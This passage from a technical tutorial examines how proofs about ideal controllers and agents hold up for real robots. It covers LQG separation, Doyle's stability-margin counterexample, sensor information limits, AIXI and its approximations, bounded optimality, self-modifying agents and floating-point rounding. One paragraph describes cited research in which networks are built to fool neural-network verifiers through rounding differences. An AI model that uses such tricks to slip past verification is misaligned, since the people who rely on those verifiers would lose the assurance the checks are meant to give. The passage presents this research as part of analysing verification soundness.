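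If a module passes n independent tests without violating its contract, one can be 95% confident that its rate of violations is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand. If every test had an obstacle in the robot's path and the robot takes ten images a second, that rate would mean about one violation for every 100 seconds the robot spends with an obstacle ahead of it. To claim more, the engineers have to run many more tests or build a controller that can tolerate a single bad image. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, which is why the contract is limited to daylight and this building, and why the robot needs a runtime monitor, a program that detects when it has got dark.

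## Check what noisy sensors do to the guarantee

A perception contract limits how wrong a reading can be. It doesn't determine how a robot should act when every reading is slightly wrong, or whether a proof of optimality that assumes perfect readings still holds, though in one important case it does.

### Linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise

Control engineers call this case the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, or LQG:

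```
x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)
y(t)   = C·x(t) + v(t)
cost   = expected sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu
```

Here x is the state, u the control, y the sensor reading, w the random disturbances to the robot's motion and v the sensor noise. The designer chooses Q and R to set how heavily deviations and effort count. An LQG controller minimises a cost, while an ideal agent maximises a reward. Since a cost is a negative reward, LQG is a POMDP with an exact solution.

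If the sensor showed x exactly, the best control would be u = −Kx. This is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Lee's *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the gain K by working backwards from the last step. With a noisy sensor, the robot has only a belief about x. Because everything is linear and Gaussian, the belief is always a bell curve, and the Kalman filter computes its mean x̂ and its variance. At each step, the filter predicts where the control should have taken the state, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading.

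*Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines the separation principle as the claim that the optimal controller combines the Kalman filter and the LQR. The robot finds the best estimate of the state with the Kalman filter, then applies the LQR to it as if it were the true state, so that u = −Kx̂.

It seems odd that ignoring one's uncertainty could be optimal. The reason is easiest to see with a single state variable over a long run, where completing the square turns the total cost into

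cost = (a part that no controller can change) + g · expected sum of (u + Kx)²

for some positive constant g. With a perfect sensor the robot sets u = −Kx, and the second part vanishes. With a noisy sensor it has to guess the number −Kx, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the belief, −Kx̂. What remains is gK² times the variance of the belief.

In LQG, the robot can't make its later beliefs sharper by choosing its controls differently. A known control input moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Lee says separation holds because the estimation error does not depend on the control.

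*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) uses a small LQG problem that we can work through. It has A = 0.95, B = C = 1, a cost of x² + u² per step and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1. We can take x to be a robot's sideways distance in metres from a line on the floor. The optimal gain is K = 0.577, and with a perfect sensor the cost averages 0.0155 per step. If the sensor instead has noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the Kalman filter moves its prediction 61% of the way to each reading, its estimates are typically wrong by 7.8 cm, and the average cost rises to 0.0206. The optimal K stays the same, but the noise raises the cost by a third, and no other controller using the same sensor could avoid that increase.

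Whether a proof of separation is valid depends on which controllers it compares, because a nonlinear control law makes the state non-Gaussian. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) criticises early treatments that overlooked this. It gives a rigorous proof in continuous time and extends the result from Gaussian noise to a much wider family.

Separation depends on the quadratic cost. A quadratic cost penalizes braking 5 cm too early as much as braking 5 cm too late, which is wrong for a robot that has to stop. If the braking robot acted as if its estimate were true, it would brake at an estimated 1.0 m. The estimate is too long about as often as it is too short, so the robot would brake too late on roughly half of its approaches. Separation also fails in the tiger problem, because the optimal policy listens a second time instead of acting on its first guess.

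Separation also fails if the control affects what the sensor can detect. Sattar and colleagues study readings in which the control multiplies the state. For example, a robot finger might press on an object to measure how far its stiffness differs from a target, so that y = u·x + v, where y is the reading, u is the force, x is the difference in stiffness and v is noise. If the first estimate of x is zero, the LQG controller applies no force, so the reading is only noise. The estimate then stays at zero, and the finger never presses. Sattar and colleagues prove that in some settings of this kind the LQG control is a local maximum of the cost. They also show that the estimation error stays bounded if the part of the sensor's response that no control can cancel is enough by itself to observe the state, a condition that a designer can check.

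### The margin that disappears

The separation principle assumes that A, B and C are exactly right. They never are, so engineers also measure how wrong the model can be before the controller becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors m for which the system stays stable when a motor delivers m times the commanded push. The phase margin is the lag the loop tolerates, in degrees of a cycle. If the critical frequency is one cycle per second, a phase margin of 60° allows a delay of about 0.17 seconds.

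In continuous time, the LQR keeps the system stable when the gain in each control channel is multiplied by any m above one half, or when the phase is off by up to 60°. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on this guarantee for a controller that suppresses an aircraft's side-to-side rolling.

A robot's controller runs in discrete time, which weakens the guarantee even without sensor noise. With a perfect sensor, the line-following robot is unstable if m exceeds 1.95/0.577, or about 3.4. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes discrete-time systems in which the LQR's upper margin is arbitrarily small. *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000) points out that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases. So no single margin covers all discrete-time systems, but an engineer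 with one machine can usually recover most of the margin by sampling faster.

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that a linear-quadratic regulator has no guaranteed stability margins when a Kalman filter estimates the state. The paper proves this with a counterexample that has two state variables.

```
rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v
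```

Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The motor acts only on x₂, and the sensor measures only x₁. The sensor noise v has intensity 1, the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The standard formulas give the optimal controller, which applies the control u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q). Its filter corrects each of its two estimates at a rate of d(y − x̂₁), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10.

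Now suppose that the motor delivers m times the commanded push, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. With perfect knowledge of the state, the system is stable whenever fm is greater than 2. The motor could have a quarter of its nominal strength or a hundred times as much. With the filter in the loop, two states and two estimates evolve together, and their stability depends on a polynomial of degree four. All its coefficients have to be positive, and the last two are

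d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df  and  1 + (1 − m)df.

With f = d = 10, the second expression is positive only if m is below 1.01, and the first only if m is above 0.92. A motor just over 1% stronger than its data sheet specifies therefore makes the optimal controller unstable. Increasing q and σ increases df and shrinks the margin toward zero. Smaller values don't help much in this system, because f and d are always above 4, which keeps the upper margin below 1/16, or about 6%.

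This happens because the filter relies on a push moving the state and the estimate equally, the same fact that made separation optimal. If m is not 1, the true state receives an extra push of (m − 1)u that the estimate does not, so the estimation error depends on the control. The filter gain and the control gain together multiply that error by df before it reaches the motor again.

Doyle adds that systems that are stable without control can have the same problem. He says engineers of the time often raised q or σ, believing this made a controller more robust, but in his example it makes the controller less robust. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), his result led to much research in the 1980s on methods for restoring the lost margins. Doyle suggested designing the filter with fictitious noise, which gives up a little optimality for robustness.

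The counterexample shows that an optimal LQG controller can be fragile, not that every one is. Real designs have this problem too. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with a hand-tuned one for LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin.

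### The limit a sensor sets for every policy

A more robust controller tolerates a wrong model better, and a better filter extracts more from the sensor readings, but neither can provide information missing from those readings. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) uses this limit to derive an upper bound on the reward of any policy. The bound applies to a neural network of any size, and also to an ideal agent that could find the best POMDP policy, which is usually too hard to compute.

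Take a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1. The bound needs two numbers. One is R⊥, the highest expected reward that the robot could get without looking at its sensor. The other is the mutual information I between the reading and the state, which measures how much a reading reveals about the state on average. The best achievable reward is then at most the largest p for which

p·ln(p/R⊥) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − R⊥)) ≤ I.

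Majumdar and colleagues call this p the task-relevant information potential. We can see why it is a limit by comparing the robot's world with a second one, in which the readings are just as varied but have nothing to do with the state. No policy can learn about the state from its readings there, so every policy earns at most R⊥. The left-hand side measures how much a reward of p would differ from a reward of R⊥, and that difference cannot exceed I, which measures how much the two worlds differ statistically.

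Suppose one of two corridors is blocked, each equally likely, and a sensor identifies the blocked one correctly 85% of the time. Choosing blindly succeeds half the time, so R⊥ = 0.5. The reading carries 0.27 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the largest p that satisfies the inequality is 0.85. The robot achieves this by taking the corridor the sensor indicates is open.

The bound is sometimes much looser. If the left corridor is the blocked one nine times out of ten, a robot that always goes right succeeds 90% of the time. The same sensor is then too weak to justify ever going left, so no policy can do better than 90%. The formula still gives a valid upper bound, but that bound is above 99%, so it excludes almost nothing.

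For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the inequality backwards from the last step. One test has a row of five cells with a goal and a pool of lava. A robot that goes left, right, right reaches the goal from any starting cell without using its sensor, and earns 3.425 out of a possible 5. With a sensor that returns random answers, their upper bound is 3.5. In another test, a robot has to catch a ball without knowing in advance which way it will drift. A controller with a perfect sensor earned more than the bound for a noisy one, which proves that no algorithm using the noisy sensor can match it.

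In their obstacle-avoidance test, which is the closest to practice, a robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and chooses one of ten prepared manoeuvres after a single reading from a depth sensor. The reward is 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. With a 5-ray sensor, the upper bound on any policy's average reward is 0.79, with 95% confidence. A fairly simple neural network with a 50-ray sensor reached about 0.86, so we can tell that the 50-ray sensor is better for this task without finding the best 5-ray policy. A claimed guarantee of 90% safety with the 5-ray sensor on these obstacles would have to be wrong.

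The method requires a finite list of actions, bounded rewards and an accurate model of the sensor. It also calculates I as if nobody were steering the robot, which can make I far too large. If a quantity varies with standard deviation r and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, each reading gives at most ½·ln(1 + r²/s²) nats of information. For an uncontrolled robot that drifts by about 1 m and has a sensor with 10 cm noise, this limit is 2.3 nats. A controller that holds the robot within about 1 cm reduces the limit to 0.005 nats, because the readings are then nearly all noise.

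Pacelli and Theodorou deal with this by means of the Gibbs variational principle, an inequality from statistical physics. Let P be the real control loop and Q the imaginary one in which the readings have nothing to do with the state. For every β > 0,

expected cost in P ≥ −(1/β)·ln(expected value of exp(−β·cost) in Q) − D/β.

D is the information that the sensor delivers over the whole run. The other term on the right, called the free energy, is close to the average cost in Q when β is small and to the lowest possible cost when β is large. One calculates the right-hand side for the best blind sequence of controls and then picks the β that gives the strongest bound.

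D still depends on the controller, but a controller with total cost J must keep the state close to its target, which puts an upper bound on D. That in turn gives a lower bound Φ(J) on the cost, so the optimal cost J* must satisfy J* ≥ Φ(J*). Since Φ decreases as J increases, J = Φ(J) has exactly one solution, and J* is at least that large. The solution can be computed by bisection.

This version handles unbounded costs and continuous controls, so it can be tested on LQG, where the optimal cost is known. On the line-following problem, its lower bound is over half the optimal cost when the sensor noise is about 2, and over 80% when the noise is about 10. But the sensor is nearly useless even at a noise of 2, because x has a standard deviation of only 0.32 without any control. In a simulation of a car that tracks a figure of eight at constant speed with a low-noise position sensor, the bound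 was about a tenth of the cost that a standard controller achieved. The optimal cost lies somewhere between the two. The older way of calculating D gave a negative bound there, which is uninformative because costs are never negative.

### The braking robot with a 5 cm sensor

Suppose the errors of the braking robot's range sensor are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A Gaussian error has no maximum, so some reading's error will eventually exceed any limit a proof assumes. The designers assume errors below 15 cm. Ignoring processing time, the robot needs 1.0 m to stop and covers 0.2 m before the next reading, so they make it brake as soon as a reading is 1.35 m or less. The proof is that, if the assumption holds, a reading above 1.35 m means the obstacle is more than 1.20 m away, so it will still be more than 1.0 m away at the next reading.

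Only overestimates are dangerous, and a Gaussian error exceeds three standard deviations in that direction with probability 0.00135. With 10 independent readings a second, this happens about once every 74 seconds, or nearly 400 times in an eight-hour shift, so the proof's assumption, taken literally, is false.

Crashes are much rarer than one every 74 seconds, because most of the bad readings come when nothing is close, and reading 2.50 m as 2.66 m does not change what the robot does. A bad reading matters only if it is the last one that could start the brakes in time, with the obstacle between 1.0 and 1.2 m away. Even then, the error has to lift the reading above 1.35 m. That takes 16 cm at 1.19 m, but 25 cm at 1.10 m, which is five standard deviations. If the readings fall at random points along the approach, the robot brakes too late on about one approach in 14,000. It then typically needs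 about a centimetre more room than it has, and touches the obstacle at roughly 0.2 m/s. A robot that makes a thousand approaches a day would touch an obstacle this way about once a fortnight.

In theory, violations fall quickly as the allowance grows. With an allowance of 29 cm instead of 15 cm, a robot in continuous use would break the assumption about once a year. But that figure depends on the sensor's errors following the Gaussian curve out to one reading in 300 million, and hardly anyone has tested a sensor enough to check this.

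Filtering seems a less drastic remedy, but the filter has to account for motion between readings. The average of four independent readings has a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, so the 15 cm allowance becomes six standard deviations, and noise alone would cause one violation in about three years. The readings in a plain average are 0.15 seconds old on average, and the robot has covered 0.3 m in that time, which is twice the allowance. A Kalman filter corrects for this by subtracting the distance the robot has driven since each reading. Unless its model also includes moving people, it doesn't correct for a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, who covers the whole 15 cm in 0.15 seconds.

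Averaging also reduces only the errors that differ from one reading to the next. Suppose half of the variance comes from something that lasts for several readings, such as a dark surface that weakens the echo. The average of four readings then has a standard deviation of 4.0 cm instead of 2.5 cm, and violations occur about every 23 minutes instead of every three years. A constant error is worse. If a dirty lens adds 20 cm to every reading, the robot brakes too late on one approach in four, however many readings it averages, and hits the obstacle at up to 0.45 m/s.

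Some sensor errors don't follow a bell curve. In the depth sensor that Majumdar and colleagues modelled, each ray has a 10% chance of missing an obstacle and reporting the maximum range. If the braking robot's sensor missed one reading in ten like this, the robot would brake too late on about 3% of its approaches, even if all its other readings were perfect. That is more than 400 times the rate from Gaussian noise. An engineer should therefore find out how often the sensor misses obstacles and how long its errors last before working on the filter.

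### Verdicts

LQG optimality holds unchanged for a robot that meets the theorem's premises, and the formulas give how much the noise adds to the cost. The premises include that the true cost is quadratic and that the control does not affect what the sensor can observe. If the model is only approximately right, the theorem does not even guarantee that the robot is stable.

LQR's guaranteed stability margins do not carry over to LQG. Each LQG design has its own margins, and an engineer can check stability by calculating them and comparing them with the measured strength and delay of the motors.

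The limits a sensor places on performance apply to all policies, so they hold unchanged for every robot with the modelled sensor and task. They can be used to disprove a claim of good performance, but not to show that a robot performs well.

With noisy sensors, the braking proof's guarantee weakens by an amount that can be calculated, from "never hits a stationary obstacle" to "brakes too late on about one approach in 14,000". This figure holds only if the errors are independent and Gaussian, which someone has to test on the actual sensor. Some barrier functions account for measurement error in the theorem itself, but they also need a limit on the error that holds in practice.

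## Check what limited computing time does to the guarantee

The braking calculations so far have ignored the robot's processing time. If the processor takes up to 0.1 seconds to turn a reading into a brake command, the robot travels up to 0.2 m further before braking, so the designers have to raise the braking threshold from 1.35 m to 1.55 m. Because the delay has a known limit, we can compute the loss it causes, which is small here.

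An ideal agent may be defined as taking the best action, however long that action would take to compute. A proof about such an agent therefore carries over to a robot only if some real program does what the definition requires, or comes measurably close.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine defines its prior. If some program could, someone could write an environment that contains a copy of that program and compares each of the agent's actions with the copy's. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two agree, and 1 on every turn after the first disagreement.

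AIXI always agrees with its own copy, so it receives no reward. It learns to predict this, and the value it expects from continuing to agree falls towards zero. But the environment is computable, so AIXI gave it some positive weight w at the start, and no observation has lowered that weight. AIXI must therefore expect a value of at least w from disagreeing (with values scaled so that a reward of 1 on every turn is worth 1). Eventually this exceeds the value it expects from agreeing, so AIXI deviates from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

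The proof rules out any program that always gives AIXI's exact action. A weaker goal is an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever we stop it and eventually settles on the right one. Functions with such an algorithm are called limit computable. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent meant to guide practical research. In its original form with an unending future, AIXI is not limit computable, at least for some universal machines.

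One cause is ties between actions. If two actions both look worth 0.7312 after a billion steps of calculation, they may be exactly equal or may differ in a later digit, and more calculation may never settle which. The other cause is that the original value function only counts rewards in futures that go on forever. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent passes up an action that gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and chooses one that gives a tiny reward once, after which the world continues.

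Leike and Hutter avoid both problems with two changes. Their agent accepts any action within ε of the best, so it doesn't need to detect ties. Its value function counts each reward as it arrives, so computing it doesn't require knowing whether the world will end. The resulting agent is limit-computable and approximately optimal.

This is little help to a robot that has to act within 0.1 seconds, because its provisional answer by then may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody can compute how bad. Other versions have the same drawback. Wyeth and Hutter favour a variant called reflective AIXI partly because it has an anytime algorithm that uses random numbers, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Neither result gives a time by which the answer will be good enough.

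AIXI is incomputable because of its environment class. If an agent knows its environment, and a program can compute that environment's probabilities and the discount factors, then a program can also find an approximately optimal policy, because discounting lets it ignore everything after some distant turn. This also holds for an agent uncertain between a finite number of simulators. So the theorem doesn't apply to a robot whose designers have chosen such a class, although finding the policy may still take far too long.

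### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter uses encryption to distinguish efficient use of observations from efficient use of computing time. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI needs very little further information to learn how to decrypt, because the key already determines the answer. But working out the answer means finding the prime factors of an enormous number, and AIXI's definition ignores the computing time this takes.

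Marcus Hutter designed AIXItl to account for limited computing time. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and run for at most t steps per turn. On each turn, a program must output an action and an estimate of the expected reward.

1. Before the first turn, it generates every string up to a certain length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward under AIXI's prior.
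2. It discards programs longer than l bits, and sets a program's claim to zero on any turn when the program exceeds t steps.
3. On every turn, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as the claim of any program within these limits. The guarantee covers only rewards that a program can justify by proof, so a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions in time may not be chosen. Hutter also notes that the program chosen on one turn may have to continue a strategy that another program began, like a chess player who takes over a stranger's game.

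There are about 2^l programs to run, so each turn takes time of order t · 2^l. If t is one millisecond and l is 20 bits, a turn takes 17 minutes. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary text encoding, a turn takes about 4 × 10^19 years, or three billion times the age of the universe. Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large". The search for proofs before the first turn takes even longer.

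AIXItl shows that a computable agent can be proved optimal against a very wide class of rivals. Its running time is specific to this algorithm, so it does not rule out faster agents for narrower tasks. A faster processor helps AIXItl little, because doubling the speed allows only one more bit of program length. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits on time and program length rise also depends on how much its proof system can prove.

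### Planning when the state is hidden

The standard question about a POMDP is whether any policy has an expected total reward above a given threshold. According to results that Leike and Hutter cite, this problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for PSPACE-complete problems, though nobody has proved it. The result applies even if actions never change the hidden state, as when a robot only has to find out which shelf holds a part.

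Hardness theorems of this kind are about the worst POMDPs of each size. Given the theorem, there is very unlikely to be a planner that is both exact and fast on every POMDP. Some POMDPs are still easy, such as the tiger problem, which we solved earlier with a few lines of arithmetic. An engineer whose planner solves the robot's own POMDP in time can ignore the theorem.

With discounting, undecidability comes from exact equality between values, as with AIXI's ties, and is just as harmless. A planner can cut off a discounted future and still bound its error, as in the unending POMDP. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, planning 104 turns ahead gives the best achievable value to within 0.1, and planning further reduces the error. This eventually answers the threshold question unless the best value exactly equals the threshold. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 0.1 doesn't need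 an answer in that case. Without discounting, the planner cannot cut off the future this way.

The remaining obstacle is computing time. With only two actions and two observations, 104 turns have 4^104 possible histories, or about 4 × 10^62. Practical planners avoid listing them all by grouping similar beliefs or sampling a small number of possible futures, but the guarantee then depends on how good the grouping or sample is.

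### Monte Carlo AIXI as a test

Joel Veness and colleagues tried sampling on AIXI itself. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes their agent, MC-AIXI, which replaces both halves of AIXI's formula. It replaces the set of all programs with models that predict the next bits from a limited number of recent ones. An algorithm called context-tree weighting computes the weighted average of these models exactly and quickly. To plan, the agent samples some hundreds or thousands of possible futures, a few turns deep, instead of working through every one.

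Part of AIXI's guarantee still holds when computing time is limited. If the real environment follows fixed rules that depend only on the last n turns, and the agent's memory covers at least n turns, the average squared error in its value estimates shrinks roughly as log b / b over b turns. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its average reward should approach the best possible. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for this last claim "isn't completely rigorous".

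The theorem behind it also assumes that the agent plans to the end of its life, which their program doesn't have the computing time to do. AIXI gathers information whenever this would help later. A planner that looks five turns ahead gives no value to information that only becomes useful on the sixth, so Veness and colleagues made the agent take random actions from time to time. The program therefore follows a different policy from the one in the theorem.

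MC-AIXI nevertheless came close to the best possible reward on eight small problems, including the tiger problem. In an extended version of that problem, the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before it can open a door. MC-AIXI averaged a reward of 3.97 per turn on this version, while a simpler planner with the same learned model averaged −0.97. The largest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which the agent saw only 16 bits per turn. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

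These results needed a lot of computation. The tiger problem has only two hidden states, but near-optimal play took 25,000 turns of experience and 10.6 seconds of search for each action on an eight-core workstation. The braking robot travels 21 m in that time. Computers are faster now, but a robot's problem is also much larger than the tiger problem.

More computation cannot correct a model class that excludes the real environment. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) described a good practical approximation as an open problem, twenty years after AIXI. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) points out that every earlier approximation fixed its model class in advance, which causes errors that no amount of data removes. The agent in that paper accepts new models from a human operator while it runs. The guarantee compares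 the agent with the best models it has received, so the operator still has to supply good ones.

Designers today would probably train a neural network to predict the environment instead. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, derives how far such a network can mislead a planner. Suppose that the network's predictions over a training episode are worse than those of the ideal mixture ξ by η bits on average. Choose a number c, and let δ be the probability that the robot in use reaches a situation more than c times as likely there as it was in training. With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of a policy's value differs from the ideal mixture's by at most

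δ + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2).

For η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.08. It doesn't give us the computable loss we want, because δ depends on the policy, and the planner chooses the policy. If the network wrongly predicts high rewards on a ramp the robot never drove on in training, a good planner will send the robot there. δ is then close to 1, and the bound rules out no possible loss. Suwandi proves that neither term of the bound can be left out.

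η is also hard to measure. Suwandi warns that a low error on test data does not establish it, and nobody can compute the ideal predictions of AIXI's own mixture to compare against. If the environment class is a finite set of simulators, engineers can compute ξ and estimate η. If they also forbid policies that leave the situations covered in training, the bound becomes a usable guarantee.

### The best program for a given machine

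All these approximations aim at an agent that ignores computing time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian propose a different aim. They point out that a chess program may be certain to find the right move eventually and still take 10^50 times too long. Having the program choose the best calculations to run would also take time, and that choice is often harder than the original problem.

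They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of programs it can run, and E the environment. A program is bounded-optimal if it solves

arg max over l in L(M) of V(l running on M, E),

where V is the value that the agent actually achieves, delays included. If the machine can run only finitely many programs, a best one certainly exists, so the definition never demands the impossible.

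A mail-sorting machine, an example from Russell and Subramanian with numbers invented here, shows how this works. A quick method reads an address in 0.2 seconds and is right 80% of the time. A careful method takes 0.7 seconds and is right 95% of the time. Half of the letters reach the sorting gate after 0.5 seconds and the other half after 1 second. The careful method alone sorts 47.5% of letters correctly, because it finishes too late for half of them. The quick method alone sorts 80% correctly. The best of these programs runs the quick method and then the careful one, uses the careful answer if it is ready in time, and sorts 87.5% correctly. On a processor half as fast, the careful method never finishes in time, so the best program is the quick method alone.

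Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines in a broad class of real-time environments. For more complicated programs they prove a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Such a program does at least as well as any other on sufficiently hard problems if its machine is faster by some constant factor. They also handle unknown deadlines by running a version of the program designed for one second, then versions for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. When the deadline comes, the last version to finish had at least a quarter of the available time, so a processor four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

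Bounded optimality suits a robot much better than perfect rationality does, because a theorem about it already takes the processor into account. It is still relative to E, which the designers have to get right, and it sets no minimum standard of performance. If the braking robot's processor needed ten seconds per reading, the best program might never drive or, if the reward were badly chosen, might drive anyway and crash.

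*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) takes this approach further by counting all of an agent's work, including reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to compute. AIXI's definition doesn't account for the computation an agent avoids by reusing earlier results. For example, a robot that maps a warehouse on its first day can use that map every day afterwards instead of rebuilding it.

### When an imperfect agent can rewrite itself

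A bounded-optimal program does the best it can with limited computing time. For self-modification, however, an agent slightly worse than ideal does not get a guarantee only slightly weaker than the ideal agent's.

Stephen Omohundro argued that a rational agent would not change its own goals, since a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). On every turn, their agent chooses an action and the policy it will use on the next turn. It foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its present utility function. The utilities and probabilities it assigns depend on a modification only through the actions that result. Under these conditions, an agent that always maximises expected utility loses nothing by being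 able to modify itself, because its later policies are as good as its first.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that the agent's performance can deteriorate exponentially if its choice at the start is only within ε of the best. A planner with limited computing time typically makes such a choice.

If the policy in use at step t loses an amount δ from then on, discounting reduces this loss to γ^(t−1) · δ as measured from the start. The agent tolerates a loss of ε at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss.

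Tětek and colleagues give an example of this. An agent earns 1 on each step if it works and 0 if it doesn't. With γ = 0.99, it can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100 from any step onwards. Its first policy works and hands over to a second policy, which works and hands over to a third, and so on until step 917. From step 918 onwards, every policy does nothing. Discounted to the first step, the lost rewards total just under 0.01, so an agent with ε = 0.01 may accept the plan. If it does, at ten steps a second it stops working for good after about a minute and a half.

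They compare this with three other imperfections, each in an agent that always takes the action it rates best. The table gives the largest loss for each, out of a maximum of 100.

| Imperfection | Largest loss | With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice within ε of the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
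| Probabilities wrong by up to ε per step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discount factor γ, where γ* is correct | about (2(γ*)^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂γ | about 42, if γ* is 0.99 and γ is 0.98 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps after which the agent values a reward half as much. (Tětek and colleagues print the short formula without the minus sign, but it follows from their definition of k.)

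The utility error causes a loss of at most 2ε on each step. The belief error can cause a larger loss because a small mistake can repeat on every step. Suppose a robot can choose between two routes and believes that each carries a 1% risk per step of a permanent breakdown, when in fact one carries no risk and the other 2%. The robot has no reason to prefer the safe route, and if it takes the other one, it loses about two thirds of the achievable reward. The upper limit of 99.5 is therefore not absurdly high.

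None of these last three losses grows with time. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs still rejects every modification it believes is harmful, whether at step 1 or step 900. An agent that optimises imperfectly may accept such a modification, because discounting makes the harm look negligible if it is far enough in the future.

All the figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would choose its policies so perversely, and they assume that it can rewrite itself freely and that no operator corrects it. The result shows that "within ε of the best" is too weak a premise for the guarantee that people want. How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. Owners who really don't care about step 918 have lost only 0.01, but owners who introduced discounting just to make the planning manageable are left with a robot that no longer works.

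A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the software in memory that the robot can't write to. If the robot must be able to change its policy, the designer can require every new policy to be within ε of the best at the moment it takes over, without discounting the loss back to the start. The policy for step 918 would fail that test because it falls short of the best by 100, and the limit is 0.01. If every new policy passes, the goal-preservation theorem holds with a loss of at most ε at any step, but someone has to check each change.

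### Real numbers and machine numbers

Even a fixed program may fail to execute the policy in the proof, because proofs usually use real numbers and processors round them. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the exact result needs a 25th digit. The order of addition can therefore change the result. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1.

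Suppose the braking robot measures time by adding 0.1 to a 32-bit floating-point number ten times a second, and brakes if its last sensor reading is more than 0.2 seconds old. The proof that it never acts on old readings holds for exact arithmetic on real numbers. But after about three weeks of continuous running, the clock reaches 2,097,152 seconds, where neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.25 apart, so adding 0.1 no longer changes it. If the sensor then fails, the computed age of its last reading never exceeds 0.2 seconds and the robot keeps driving. Counting ticks with a sufficiently large integer avoids the error.

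A neural network adds up thousands of products for each output, so rounding has many more opportunities to matter. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found small changes to images that altered a network's answer, even though a verifier had certified that no such change could. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the exact real-valued output are correct. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this is not enough for a deployed network, because its actual output depends on the precision of the processor and the order in which it adds, which may change from one run to the next. They built networks that behave differently when these details change, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this.

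Those networks were designed to deceive a verifier, and ordinary networks are much less sensitive to rounding. Near 1.35 m, rounding changes a distance by less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, far less than the braking robot's 15 cm allowance. Rounding is most dangerous when a proof leaves no allowance, large numbers nearly cancel, or someone else supplied the network. An engineer can bound the rounding error for the processor and software in use and subtract it from the allowance, but must recalculate the bound if the robot gets a new processor.

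### Tests in place of proofs

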